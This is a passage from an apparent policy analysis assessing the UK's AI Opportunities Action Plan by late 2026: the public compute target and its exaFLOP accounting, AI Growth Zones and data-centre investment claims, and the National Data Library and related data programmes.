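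- From the 2024 level, it is 420 ÷ 2 = 210 times.
- A twentyfold increase on 2024 would have meant only 40 exaFLOPs.

Isambard-AI was still unfinished when the Plan came out in January 2025, so ministers could have argued for the 2024 baseline and claimed within months to be halfway to the twentyfold target. To their credit, they chose a more demanding baseline of 21 exaFLOPs, which already includes Isambard-AI and consists almost entirely of it. Isambard-AI therefore adds nothing to the expansion from 21 to 420 exaFLOPs, but the UK government's progress report cites its launch as evidence that the government is "already making good" on the twentyfold commitment.

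The expansion had barely begun by late 2026. The government has not published a figure in exaFLOPs for Zenith. An unsigned website, *UK public-sector AI compute*, puts Dawn at 1 exaFLOP, which would make Zenith about 6 and the AIRR as a whole about 27, or 6% of the 2030 target. But the Roadmap always scheduled most of the spending late, with about £750 million of the AIRR money coming from 2027 onwards. Waiting makes sense when chips are getting cheaper, but it leaves little time to recover from a delay like Edinburgh's.

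### What counts as a calculation

A chip can do far more calculations each second when it stores each number less precisely. AI models can often work with 8 bits per number, while many scientific simulations need 64. The government calls its unit the "AI exaFLOP" but does not state the unit's precision in the Plan, the Roadmap or the figures it published in January 2026.

The government's figure of 21 exaFLOPs is almost certainly a theoretical 8-bit peak, and real programs run well below it. Divided among 5,448 chips, it comes to about 3.9 million billion calculations per second per chip. That is close to the maximum Nvidia advertises for this type of chip in 8-bit arithmetic, which includes a doubling for a technique that skips some of the zeros. At 64 bits, the chip's maximum is more than fifty times lower.

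This leaves a loophole in the target. Newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is even faster. If officials started counting 4-bit calculations, they could report a large increase without buying more chips. The target would be firmer if the government specified the precision now.

The best-known world ranking of supercomputers avoids this problem by giving every machine the same 64-bit test. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reported that Isambard-AI fell from 11th in November 2025 to 15th a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Both fell because other countries had added faster machines.

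### What the expansion would cost

Clifford argued that a twentyfold expansion would need less than twenty times the money. The Plan assumes that by 2030 each pound spent on GPUs will buy 8 times as much computing, so twenty times the capacity would cost 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 times as much as the original. The Plan also assumes that chips will need a quarter of the power, presumably for the same amount of computing, so electricity use would be 20 ÷ 4 = 5 times as high.

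Isambard-AI cost about £10.7 million per exaFLOP. At that price, the other 399 exaFLOPs would cost around £4.3 billion. The government has set aside a little over £1 billion, or about £2.5 million per exaFLOP, so the average price must be less than a quarter of Isambard-AI's. The Plan's eightfold improvement would be more than enough if the government bought everything in 2030. But researchers need machines before then, when each exaFLOP costs more, and the budget also has to cover more than chips.

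The price of one recent machine suggests that computing is getting cheaper about as fast as Clifford assumed. Sunrise, a supercomputer for nuclear fusion research, has a capacity of 6.76 exaFLOPs, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer*. The government put £45 million towards it, according to National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*. That is about £6.7 million per exaFLOP, nearly 40% less than Isambard-AI. An eightfold improvement over five years requires the price per exaFLOP to fall by about 34% a year. A single machine is weak evidence, particularly as Sunrise's partners may have paid part of the cost.

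### Keeping up with demand

The Plan's cost argument is sound, but another of its assumptions implies that the target is too low to keep pace with AI. Clifford assumed that the computing power AI needs would keep growing fourfold a year, which is a 1,024-fold increase over five years. A twentyfold expansion would cover only about the first two years and two months of that growth. Relative to the needs of advanced AI, public capacity in 2030 would be about one-fiftieth of its 2025 level. Even at 2030 prices, keeping pace would cost 128 times as much as the original machines.

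The Plan calls for enough capacity to train "multiple AI models a year" and keep research up to date, without specifying how large those models should be. It probably never aimed to keep up fully. Much useful work, such as testing existing models or training small ones for medicine, needs far less computing than a leading commercial model. The target is reasonable for that work but much too small if the government wants researchers to be able to train the most advanced models.

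Forecasts of demand within the UK are less daunting. Salmon described a study by the consultancy Technopolis for BIST that predicts annual demand will grow from 33–40 billion GPU-hours to 1.1 trillion by 2031. A twentyfold expansion by 2030 would nearly match that roughly thirtyfold rise. But the AIRR starts from a tiny share of demand. Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million GPU-hours a year, just over 0.1% of current demand in that forecast. Technopolis also estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of demand, but it relied on a survey that probably over-represented their users, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with the number of chips.

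Salmon also reported an official evaluation of the AIRR by another consultancy, London Economics. It found that capacity was sufficient in the early period but was already showing signs of strain as start-ups began to receive time through the Sovereign AI Unit. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. These users had received free computing, so their answers are better evidence that they value the service than of what it has added to the economy.

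### Compared with the largest data centres

Leading AI companies build on a much larger scale. In the Roadmap, DSIT noted that the United States, the United Arab Emirates and several European countries were building AI sites that would each exceed one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts. These sites can be roughly compared with the AIRR by using Sunrise, which needs 1.4 megawatts for its 6.76 exaFLOPs. A one-gigawatt site full of similar machines would provide about 4,800 exaFLOPs, or somewhat less after allowing for cooling. The AIRR's target for 2030 is about a tenth of that, and its capacity in late 2026 was well under one per cent of it.

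These sites are for commercial use, and no British minister has proposed a public machine of that size. Still, the gap limits what the country's "sovereign" computing can do. At a Commons committee hearing in April 2026, recorded in the House of Commons' *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the chair said that UK capacity was growing but remained well behind that of the United States and China. The chair added that this limited the country's ability to train large frontier models on its own, and that many British firms relied on overseas cloud services.

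### Security, energy and partners abroad

The government has reported less on recommendations 5 and 6 than on the machines themselves. In its progress report, it announced that DSIT, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre had set up a research programme on secure AI computing systems, but it gave no results. DSIT also promised to reserve part of the AIRR for new types of chip, which was one of Clifford's ideas for helping British hardware companies. UKRI is to build a public collection of real research tasks for testing machines, so that buyers don't reject an unfamiliar design only because the usual tests favour established products.

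DSIT said every new AIRR system would have "clear sustainability metrics". The examples in the progress report instead concern placing private data centres near low-carbon power. Public machines use little electricity by comparison, but using five times as much would noticeably raise bills for the universities that host them.

The Roadmap set out the government's promised approach to international partnerships. British researchers can use some of Europe's largest supercomputers through EuroHPC, a European programme that the UK had already joined, and DSIT mentioned recent collaborations with Canada and France. The progress report's section on infrastructure lists no new agreement. Parsons did find one benefit in Britain's slowness. Because European centres have already installed large GPU machines like the one planned for Edinburgh, scientists have had time to adapt much of their software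 before the Edinburgh machine arrives.

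## AI Growth Zones and private data centres

AI Growth Zones, the subject of recommendation 4, are areas where the government helps private companies build large data centres, mainly by speeding up planning permission and connections to the electricity grid. Companies pay for the buildings and computers, so this part of the Plan depends far more on private money than the public supercomputers do. The government designated five zones between January 2025 and January 2026, and said it would choose a small number of others. The total was still five on 23 November 2026, when the House of Commons Library published its briefing *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026).

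Engineers measure the size of a data centre by the most electricity it can draw. A zone must be able to support at least 500 megawatts (MW), about twenty times the 24 MW planned for the Edinburgh supercomputer. The UK's data centres have a total capacity of about 2 gigawatts (GW), and the government estimates that the country will need 6 GW by 2030. If all five zones reached the minimum size, they would supply 2.5 GW of the missing 4 GW. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) implies a wider gap, because its 6 GW is for AI data centres alone and much of the existing 2 GW serves ordinary computing.

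### How the government chose the sites

The first zone was Culham in Oxfordshire, home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The government named it in January 2025 and invited other areas to bid a month later, as City AM reported in *Call for UK regions to bid to become AI Growth Zones*. Culham was to start with 100 MW and grow to 500 MW.

Later applicants faced a stricter test. Councils, mayors, developers and energy firms could all apply, and the UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025) guidance told them to show that their site had:

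- at least 500 MW of power by 2030, with a letter from the grid operator or a detailed plan to generate electricity on site
- enough water for a data centre of that size
- at least 100 acres of land ready for building by 2028
- planning permission, or a credible plan to get it by 2028
- letters of support from the local authorities.

Officials warned applicants that the government's ability to bring forward a power connection was "extremely limited", and that sites relying on such help were unlikely to be viable. They wanted sites that already had most of what a data centre needs. Choosing sites this way is sensible, but it makes the effect of a designation hard to measure.

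In the North East zone, for example, *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that ten large data centres got planning permission in March 2025, six months before the government designated the zone, and that no others were planned. EuropeanPowell, a critic of the programme, was summarising research by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption and had advised on it. In Oxfordshire, the district council that covers Culham granted one relevant permission in 2025, down from five in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. These numbers give no sign of a rush to build, but they are too small to show that designation failed, and a developer can take more than a year to prepare an application.

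### Planning permission

A developer normally applies for planning permission to the local council, which may never have dealt with a large data centre. *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (DSIT, November 2025) promised a national team of planning experts, with £4.5 million to advise councils and give them grants. Ministers would also use existing powers to protect land in the English zones from other development. If an application stalled, they could take it over and decide it themselves.

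DSIT also proposed that national planning policy should give "significant weight" to the zones. The policy now in force in England is broader, and requires councils to give substantial weight to the national need for data centres whether or not the site is in a zone. Sites outside the zones benefit too, so designation gives less of a planning advantage than DSIT first suggested.

Developers of very large projects can opt into the system for nationally significant infrastructure, in which the Secretary of State decides instead of the council. DSIT said these decisions should take about 18 months but often take longer, and it was considering a 12-month limit. It expected councils to keep deciding on most AI data centres. But Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, mapped the industry and found that most new capacity will bypass local planning.

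Both can be right, because a few large projects make up much of the total capacity. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), a newsletter for building contractors, quotes figures from the energy regulator, Ofgem, on data centres waiting for a grid connection. Only 40 of about 315 projects are for 500 MW or more, but they account for 43% of the capacity. Most applications could therefore be decided locally while ministers decide on a large share of the building.

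### Connecting to the grid

DSIT called slow grid connections the "single biggest blocker" for the zones. According to Ofgem, the connection queue for large electricity users, including data centres, grew from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025. About 73 GW of that was for data centres, twelve times what the government says the country needs by 2030. Much of the queue is probably speculative, since a developer can apply at several sites and build at only one, or apply in the hope of selling a site with a connection. Those applications delay projects that are ready to proceed.

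DSIT's package gave developers in the zones several ways round the queue:

- **Reallocation:** when another project drops out, the zones and other strategic projects get first call on its capacity.
- **Reservation:** the grid operator can hold capacity at a particular connection point until a zone needs it.
- **Self-build:** developers may be able to construct their own high-voltage lines and substations instead of waiting for the network company.
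- **Engineering help:** a new Connections Accelerator Service looks for ways to solve individual delays.

DSIT claimed its whole package would cut the wait for power by up to five years. Five months earlier, the government had told applicants that it could do very little about connection dates. New legislation partly explains the change. But DSIT still had to work with Ofgem and the system operator to rewrite the technical rules, and it was only "exploring" self-build. A year later, Clark and colleagues wrote that permission to connect could still take years.

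The Treasury's covenant of October 2026 also offers "strategic" data centres quicker connections if they pass tests on matters such as energy and local benefit. Those the government considers "exceptionally strategic" will be able to run gas turbines or other generators on site while they wait to be connected. Large projects outside the zones can therefore get some of the help that was once the main reason to locate in one.

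### Cheaper electricity in Scotland and the north

From April 2027, if the legislation is ready, data centres in some zones will pay less for electricity. The discount is up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. DSIT planned to review the scheme in 2030.

On windy days, Scottish wind farms can generate more electricity than the power lines can carry south. The system operator then pays some of them to switch off and pays power stations closer to customers to switch on. A data centre in Scotland can use the surplus locally, which reduces these payments. DSIT said the discount would pass the savings on to the data centres that made them possible, at no extra cost to other billpayers.

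But a data centre still needs power when the wind drops and there is no surplus to use. If it gets the discount on every unit, the savings on windy days have to be large enough to cover the discount on calm days. DSIT left the exact method to a consultation, and the promise to other billpayers depends on getting it right.

DSIT estimated that a 500 MW data centre could save up to £80 million a year. At full power all year, the site would use 500 × 8,760 = 4.38 million MWh, and a discount of £24 per MWh would save it £105 million. DSIT's figure seems to assume the site runs at about three-quarters of full power. On the same assumption, the saving in the North East would be about £47 million.

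These sums are large, but British power would still cost more than American power. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank cited by Clark and colleagues, found that powering a data centre costs about four times as much in the UK as in the United States. To match the American price, a discount would have to cover about three-quarters of the bill. A discount of £24 per MWh would be enough only if British electricity cost £32 per MWh, and it costs several times more.

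### Investors, builders and customers

DSIT set up an AI Growth Zone Delivery Unit, due to launch in January 2026, as a single point of contact for investors. Each zone was to have an account manager and a taskforce of developers, utility companies and officials to sort out problems. The National Wealth Fund and UK Export Finance, two public finance bodies, would consider helping to fund projects, but DSIT did not commit a specific amount from either.

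The UK government also wanted the unit to help arrange "offtake", meaning customers who agree in advance to use a data centre. Lenders want to know who will pay for the computers once they are running, so a project without a large customer may never reach construction. Designation makes the least difference to the building work, because the developer still has to hire contractors and buy chips, as it would anywhere else.

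The package also varies between zones. The planning changes apply only in England, as does a rule letting councils keep all the growth in business rates (the local tax on commercial property) for 25 years. Wales and Lanarkshire get neither. The discounts don't cover Oxfordshire or Wales. Only the North East can benefit from nearly all the measures. The two Welsh zones get little beyond priority for grid connections, the Delivery Unit's help and up to £5 million each for local AI schemes.

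### The five zones

| Zone | Site or developer | Planned capacity | Claimed investment and jobs | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxfordshire | Culham, on the UK Atomic Energy Authority's site | 100 MW, then 500 MW | – | Little planning activity in the district in 2025 |
| North East | QTS at Cambois, near Blyth; Cobalt Park | At least 500 MW | £20 billion or £30 billion; 4,000 jobs | Ten data centres have permission; QTS is building at Cambois |
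| North Wales | Near planned small nuclear reactors | At least 500 MW | 3,450 jobs | Reactors still to be built |
| South Wales | Includes the former Ford engine plant in Bridgend | At least 500 MW | – | Ten data centres at Bridgend have permission |
| Lanarkshire | DataVita, with CoreWeave | 500 MW | £8.2 billion; 3,400 jobs | Dispute over the power supply |

The figure "at least 500 MW" in the table is the minimum for any zone, not a developer's plan. Ministers announced the North Wales jobs in a statement published by UK Parliament in November 2025. Powell (2026) reports the Bridgend permission in *The Data Centre Land Grab*, a hostile account by the campaigner who also writes as EuropeanPowell. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales*, a briefing from the Welsh parliament, is more even-handed. It sets jobs, investment and skills against pressure on the grid, water, land and wildlife.

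Lanarkshire has the most detailed plan. The companies involved are DataVita, a British data centre company, and CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computers. Ministers told the UK Parliament in January 2026 that their £8.2 billion project would come with £540 million for local people over 15 years. Addleshaw Goddard's *Scotland's first AI growth zone* gives the capacity as 500 MW. The law firm also puts the North East zone at £30 billion, though EuropeanPowell gives the government's figure as "up to £20bn".

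Part of the North East zone was for Stargate UK, OpenAI's plan to run its models on computers in Britain. OpenAI announced it in September 2025 with Nvidia and Nscale, a British data centre company, and named Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle, as a site. In July 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had apparently not been to a key site before announcing the project. This suggests that the plans were at an early stage when OpenAI announced them, although a company that rents computing doesn't necessarily have to inspect the building, and its partners may have done so.

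### What the investment figures cover

In its January 2026 progress report, the government said the five zones were "generating £28.2 billion in investment, creating more than 15,000 jobs". POST's *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, a briefing from Parliament's science office, calls the same investment "planned" and the jobs "expected". Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* calls the money "prospective". These descriptions are more accurate because most of the data centres did not exist yet.

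The government did not break down the £28.2 billion, but subtracting Lanarkshire's £8.2 billion leaves exactly £20 billion, which is the government's figure for the North East. That may be a coincidence. For example, the Blyth campus alone would cost £10 billion, and another £10 billion elsewhere would give the same total. Spotlight on Corruption obtained DSIT's explanation of the North East figure through a freedom of information request, according to EuropeanPowell. DSIT described it as an estimate of the extra investment *required* to use the site's electricity supply. If the remaining £20 billion is the North East figure, about 71% of the headline total was never a company's promise.

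The jobs figure is just as uncertain. In November 2025, DSIT forecast that its reforms would bring up to £100 billion of additional investment and more than 10,000 jobs, or as much as £10 million per job. Two months later, the figures were £28.2 billion and 15,000 jobs, or less than £2 million per job. "Up to" and "more than" could explain part of this fivefold gap, but its size suggests that officials calculated the two forecasts differently.

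Ministers have also given several larger totals for investment, with different dates and scopes:

| Amount | Published | What the government said it was |
|---|---|---|
| £14 billion | January 2025 | Money technology firms "committed" after the Plan, with 13,250 jobs |
| Over £25 billion | January 2025 | Private investment in new data centres announced since July 2024 |
| £28.2 billion | January 2026 | Investment in the five zones |
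| £68 billion | January 2026 | Investment "pledged since January 2025" |
| Over £100 billion | March 2026 | Private investment in AI since Labour took office in July 2024 |

These totals probably overlap, so adding them would count some projects twice. The UK government (2025) gave the £14 billion figure in a press release on the day it published the Plan, so the Plan itself is unlikely to have persuaded the companies to invest. The £25 billion comes from the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan government response*.

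The UK government gave the source of the £68 billion only as "DSIT Analysis, 2026", without listing companies or projects. The figure presumably includes the zones, which would leave about £40 billion for everything else. Adding the £25 billion from before January 2025 gives £93 billion, close to the £100 billion DSIT mentioned in March. If that is roughly how officials reached the £100 billion, most of it also consists of announcements.

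A pledge is a company's public statement of what it intends to spend, often over many years and only if it gets power and planning permission. The company can usually withdraw it without owing anyone money. A contract is firmer because a builder, supplier or customer can go to court if the company backs out. Money already spent shows up in the company's accounts and on the building site. AI Pathfinder, a data centre start-up, had a £15 billion project but raised only a little over £100 million from investors, less than 1% of that figure, before it ended (Hunt, 2026, *Michael Dell, Lord Johnson and the ‘gun to the head’ meeting*).

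### The Guardian's investigations

In March 2026 the *Guardian* reported that the British data centre industry was full of "phantom investments". It argued that some of the money was not new and some of the promised jobs were unaccounted for. *UK AI data centre investments* (2026), in the trade magazine *Capacity*, summarised the findings and the government's reply.

Nscale had promised to build the country's largest "sovereign" AI data centre in Loughton, Essex, outside the five zones, and said it had signed a contract to finish it by 2026. The *Guardian* found that the site was still a scaffolding yard. Capacity reported that DSIT also acknowledged there was no contract for a £1.9 billion investment, although a press release had said one existed. That description fits Nscale's promise, but Capacity does not name the investor.

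DSIT rejected the charge of phantom investments. It pointed to the £100 billion and said the AI industry had grown 23 times faster than the wider economy in the previous year. That growth is a fair point in DSIT's favour, but it does not show that anyone was building the promised data centres. DSIT also said it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments", so ministers had been announcing totals that their own department did not check.

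Large data centres take years to build, so an empty site does not always mean that a promised project won't go ahead. Nscale had also just raised $2 billion from investors, though it planned to spend that across Europe, North America and Asia. By October, however, the Essex project faced years of delay because the grid could not supply enough power, as Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*.

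Later that month Microsoft pulled out. It was to have been the main tenant, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*, and was the only announced customer, according to Collins's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (2026). The plan had been for 23,040 Nvidia chips, more than four times as many as in Isambard-AI. According to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026), the connection might now slip into the 2030s, and Nscale was looking for other ways to keep the project going.

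Nscale had an investor-friendly plan, backing from Nvidia and a famous customer, but it lost the customer because it could not get electricity in time. This supports DSIT's decision to make power the main test for its zones.

A zone can have the same problem, though. In July 2026 the *Guardian* alleged that the developer in Lanarkshire had misrepresented its plans to bring a nuclear reactor's worth of power to a rural site, according to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026). Six months earlier, the government had cited a new "micro-grid" in Lanarkshire, a local network with its own power sources, as proof that it was expanding computing sustainably. The selection rules required applicants to prove that they could get 500 MW by 2030, so if the *Guardian* is right, either officials accepted weak evidence or the plans changed after they had seen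 it.

### Electricity and water

Data centres use about 2.5% of the UK's electricity, and Clark and colleagues expect their consumption to quadruple by 2030, to about a tenth of what the UK uses today. Supporters and critics disagree about who would pay for this electricity and how clean it would be.

The Treasury argues that new data centres could lower other people's bills. Much of the cost of the electricity system is fixed, because wires and pylons cost about the same however much power they carry, so with more customers each would pay a smaller share. But this works only if the grid has spare capacity. If network companies have to build new lines for data centres, the fixed costs rise too, and households may pay some of them. Under the covenant, data centres should therefore cover any energy costs they create.

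Many operators pay for new wind and solar farms through power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy electricity from a particular generator. Some researchers have questioned whether these agreements reduce carbon emissions, since the wind or solar farm might have been built anyway. On-site gas turbines would add to emissions while they run.

Critics also ask whether Britain needs so much new capacity. Alexander found that much of the existing capacity is unused, and official figures support this. Data centres use 2.5% of the UK's electricity, or roughly 8 million of a little over 300 million MWh a year. Their 2 GW of capacity would use 17.5 million MWh if it ran at full power all year, so on average they run at less than half of capacity. Operators deliberately keep some room for busy periods and new customers, and older buildings may lack the power and cooling that AI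 chips need. The spare capacity therefore weakens the case for building more but doesn't disprove it.

Water gets less attention in the government's plans. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, which they must keep replacing. In the written answer *Data Centres*, Narayan (2025) said applicants for a zone must have written confirmation from their water supplier that there is enough water for 500 MW of AI infrastructure. This confirmation shows that a data centre can get the water it needs, but doesn't limit how much it may use.

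The covenant goes a little further. It encourages "closed loop" cooling, which recirculates the same water, and asks for annual reports on energy and water use. It also says a new site's total electricity use should be no more than 1.3 times what its computers use. A 500 MW site would therefore have at least 385 MW for computing and the rest for cooling and other equipment. Only strategic data centres that want the government's help have to meet the tests.

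### Jobs and local benefit

Data centres need few staff once they are running. The Blyth campus could have up to ten data centres and cost £10 billion, but Clark and colleagues expect it to create only 400 full-time jobs on site, or one permanent job for every £25 million. Construction would temporarily employ more people.

The government had claimed 4,000 jobs in Northumberland, ten times as many. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, asked where the number came from, and the government said Northumberland County Council had supplied it. Foxglove (2026), a campaign group that opposes the government's approach to data centres, then asked the council for its workings and called the calculation "shoddy". The larger figure could be defensible if it includes jobs in construction, at suppliers and in local shops, but ministers should then say that it includes them.

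Councils may gain more from tax than from jobs. DSIT estimated that English councils could keep an extra £5 million to £10 million a year in business rates from each finished site, or up to £250 million over 25 years. Lanarkshire's community fund would be worth more, averaging £36 million a year. But Addleshaw Goddard describes the total as "up to" £543 million and links it to each megawatt that comes into use, so people in Lanarkshire may get little if the power does not arrive. A 500 MW data centre there could save up to £80 million a year through the electricity discount, more than twice the fund's annual average.

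Local people had little say in the policy at senior level. Spotlight on Corruption found that ministers and top officials working on the zones met 137 businesses between July 2024 and June 2026, but only two community groups and no environmental organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026). The government replied that it welcomes the views of environmental groups and that data centres should benefit the communities that host them. The lack of senior meetings with environmental groups is hard to justify for a policy with such large effects on energy and water, even though the government needed to talk to developers and power companies and the count leaves out meetings with junior officials.

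The Treasury published its covenant the day after those findings came out, though officials must have written most of it earlier. Developers of strategic data centres will have to agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community. The plan could pay for transport, parks or town centres. The covenant says the investment should be "substantial" and reflect the size of the development, but sets no minimum.

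## Access to data and the dispute over copyright

AI developers need training data as well as computers, and Clifford devoted eight recommendations to supplying it. Recommendations 7 to 13 cover data that public bodies and private owners hold or could collect. In recommendation 24, he calls for copyright reform so that developers can copy books, pictures and web pages for training on terms at least as competitive as the EU's. By late 2026 the government had turned its old data website into a better catalogue, but the most valuable data it had promised was mostly still to come. The copyright rules on AI training had not changed.

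### How the National Data Library is meant to work

Clifford wanted a National Data Library to make valuable public data available to researchers and firms. A company working on flood warnings, for instance, might need river levels, rainfall records and land maps from three public bodies. The company would save time if it could find all three in one place, in formats its software can read.

The library is a website that helps people find data by linking to what public bodies publish "rather than holding it centrally" (Lanman and Panayotova, 2026, *The National Data Library*). Its staff group the most widely used datasets into themed collections, such as transport or the environment, with a page on what each dataset covers, who publishes it and how to get it. Other datasets are listed in a searchable directory.

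In January 2026, DSIT published a survey asking researchers and companies which data would help their work. It also set up an expert advisory group, co-chaired by the head of the Startup Coalition, which represents young technology firms. But choosing data by demand is still mostly an aspiration. The National Data Library's October roadmap (2026) lists finding out which data is in demand, and how to help make it available, under "Later", its heading for aims rather than commitments.

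Preparing data for AI means organising it so that a program can use it without a person's help. A table in a scanned document may be clear to a reader but useless to software, and a column whose name changes every year causes problems for both. In January 2026, in response to recommendation 9, DSIT published guidelines on how to structure and distribute datasets for this purpose. Public bodies don't have to follow the guidelines, because the library's roadmap leaves compulsory standards out of its scope. The roadmap also leaves out any requirement for public bodies to publish data.

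Most of the data is open to anyone, so the library has little need to control access. In a few cases users need a licence from the publisher, which the website directs them to. Privacy is also simple because, when the library launched in June 2026, it offered only non-personal, aggregated data, meaning totals and averages for groups of people (Global Government Forum, *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*, 2026).

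That protects people's privacy, but it also rules out much of the data most useful for AI. A program that predicts illness has to learn from individual patients' records. Researchers usually study such records inside a secure research environment, a protected computer system where approved users can analyse the data but take away only their results. Genomics England runs one for genetic data, but the library doesn't provide anything similar.

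The public may accept wider use of personal data if the government explains it well. Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026) found that people strongly wanted to know who could see which data and why. Ipsos ran ten online focus groups and ten interviews in early 2025, before the library had a definite form, so the findings show what worries people but not how many would object.

### What the £100 million has produced

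The government set aside over £100 million for the National Data Library in the 2025 Spending Review. A year later, few people outside the project could describe it. O'Malley wrote in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is* that until the launch it was "mostly an intriguing name, backed by little of substance". Senior civil servants told Global Government Forum that they were optimistic about the library but wanted to know what it would look like in practice.

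It turned out to be a new version of data.gov.uk, the government's open data website since 2010. The team started with the site's broken links, which made up more than 30% of the total, often because the organisation behind them had merged or closed. Lanman and Panayotova reported in November 2026 that the team had removed 60,818 broken links and repaired others, reducing the share to about 7%. This improved the site, since broken links had been users' biggest complaint, but it didn't open any new data.

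In October, Ben Spencer asked how many datasets the library had made available to accredited researchers and to commercial developers, and how long they typically waited for access. UK Parliament's *Research* (2026) records the reply from Stephanie Peacock, a minister at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which took over the library when Burnham abolished DSIT. Peacock said the team had added over 80 collection pages and the directory listed over 46,000 other datasets. She didn't give separate figures for researchers and companies because anyone can use the site, and she didn't give a typical waiting time because the government doesn't track contact between users and publishers.

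The 46,000 listings cover data that other organisations publish, and many are older than the library. The collection pages are a better measure of what the team has added, but they too mostly describe existing data. The government's accounts don't show how much of the £100 million it has spent. The money covers several years, so a modest result by late 2026 doesn't prove that it was wasted.

Recommendation 7 asked the government to identify at least five high-impact public datasets quickly and seek to make them available. The UK government's *National Data Library* (2026), a progress update from January, does not name five datasets. It describes five "kickstarter" projects instead:

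- finding households that need help with energy bills
- reducing paperwork for people with long-term health conditions
- matching adult social care to local demand
- preparing legal data from the National Archives for AI tools that advise small businesses
- helping businesses and councils use Met Office weather data.

Only the last two are clearly about giving AI developers data to build with. The projects on energy bills and health conditions would connect records within public services, which could help many people without opening a dataset to anyone else. The social care project might also help researchers. The government said it would "explore" or "test" each idea, so it had not promised to open any data.

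A sixth project, on children's early years, began in June 2026 with councils in Leeds, west London and the Liverpool area. Health visitors and nursery staff often keep separate notes on the same child, so nobody sees all the information. In September, officials were still exploring how to connect it, according to Data in government's *Connecting data to enable modern digital government* (2026). The detailed records would go only to the services that need them, and the library might eventually get a set of aggregated figures.

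On this evidence, the government has neither named nor opened the five datasets as Clifford intended. It could argue that its health and education programmes count towards the five, since it reported both in January as examples of unlocking "high impact public datasets". Both programmes are more substantial than the kickstarters.

### Health records, teaching materials and supercomputers

The Health Data Research Service is the largest of the data programmes. The government and Wellcome, a charitable foundation that funds medical research, have committed up to £600 million to it, about six times the library's budget. Research teams may currently have to apply separately to several bodies that hold NHS data, and the service would give them a single secure route to regional and national records.

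Nicola Blackwood became the service's chair in November 2025, and the government appointed Melanie Ivarsson as chief executive in January 2026. According to the January update, the service would begin delivery by December 2026, add features gradually and be fully operational in December 2030. Its main benefit is therefore up to four years away, and the government counted 38 actions as met before the service was even due to start.

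The AI Education Content Store is further along. It holds lesson plans, learning objectives and assessment materials in a consistent structure, so companies can build teaching tools that match the curriculum. But the Department for Education launched it in September 2024, four months before the Plan came out. The link in the UK government's progress report leads to a login page on what appears to be a test version of the site, which suggests that only registered users have access.

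In recommendation 10, Clifford proposed offering researchers computing time together with data they couldn't get elsewhere. Neither is much use alone, and the combination might persuade a start-up to choose Britain. The progress report says "we paired data and compute" in Bristol and Edinburgh, but its details show that both pairings are still planned. Isambard-AI "will be linked" to a new data facility described as a British Library for the AI age. The Edinburgh supercomputer "will be coupled" to a data centre next to it, but is not due to start work until 2028. The best working example is again Genomics England, whose secure platform already provides computing power alongside its genetic data.

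| Programme | Available to users by late 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| National Data Library | Over 80 collection pages and a directory of open data | Better search; help with data that isn't open |
| Five high-impact datasets | No official list | Naming and opening them |
| Guidelines for AI-ready data | Published | Any duty to follow them |
| Health Data Research Service | Leadership appointed; first services due by December 2026 | Full service in December 2030 |
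| AI Education Content Store | Teaching materials, behind a login | Wider access, if the government plans it |
| Data paired with supercomputers | Genomics England's platform | New facilities in Bristol and Edinburgh |
| Creative Content Exchange | Pilot with 12 institutions | A full marketplace |

Clifford also wanted the government to pay for new datasets and to reward companies and researchers who open up private ones (recommendations 11 and 12). The Sovereign AI Unit has begun funding OpenBind, a dataset for drug discovery. For the second recommendation, the government points to "Smart Data" schemes, on which it is spending £36 million. These let customers pass their own data from one company to another, for example to compare prices. They do not reward a company for making a dataset available to AI researchers, though they may well save people money.

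### The Creative Content Exchange

Recommendation 13 was to create a "copyright-cleared" collection of British media that AI developers around the world could license. Somebody would have to gather the material, get permission from everyone who holds rights in it, and offer it as a single package. That is slow work because one item can have many owners, such as a pop song that may involve a composer, a lyricist, several performers and a record company.

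The government had only partly agreed to this, and in June 2025 it instead announced the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where museums, archives and other owners can sell or license digital copies of their collections. By January 2026 it was in a pilot with 12 institutions, including the National Archives, the Natural History Museum and the Royal Armouries. Clifford had suggested the first two as partners.

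The exchange leaves more work to buyers and sellers than Clifford's dataset would. A developer could sign one licence for the dataset and start training, whereas on the exchange it has to find suitable collections, agree terms and combine the material. A standard licence would make that easier. The exchange should be quicker to set up, and owners keep more control. But 12 cultural institutions can't offer the range of news, television, music and fiction that "British media" suggests.

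Clifford's two recommendations on copyright are also in tension. Under number 13, developers would pay for British works, while reform under number 24 would let them copy many works without paying, as long as they had lawful access. The exchange could still sell good descriptions, high-quality scans and material that isn't online, but a wider legal exception would give developers less reason to buy ordinary text and pictures.

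### What UK law allows

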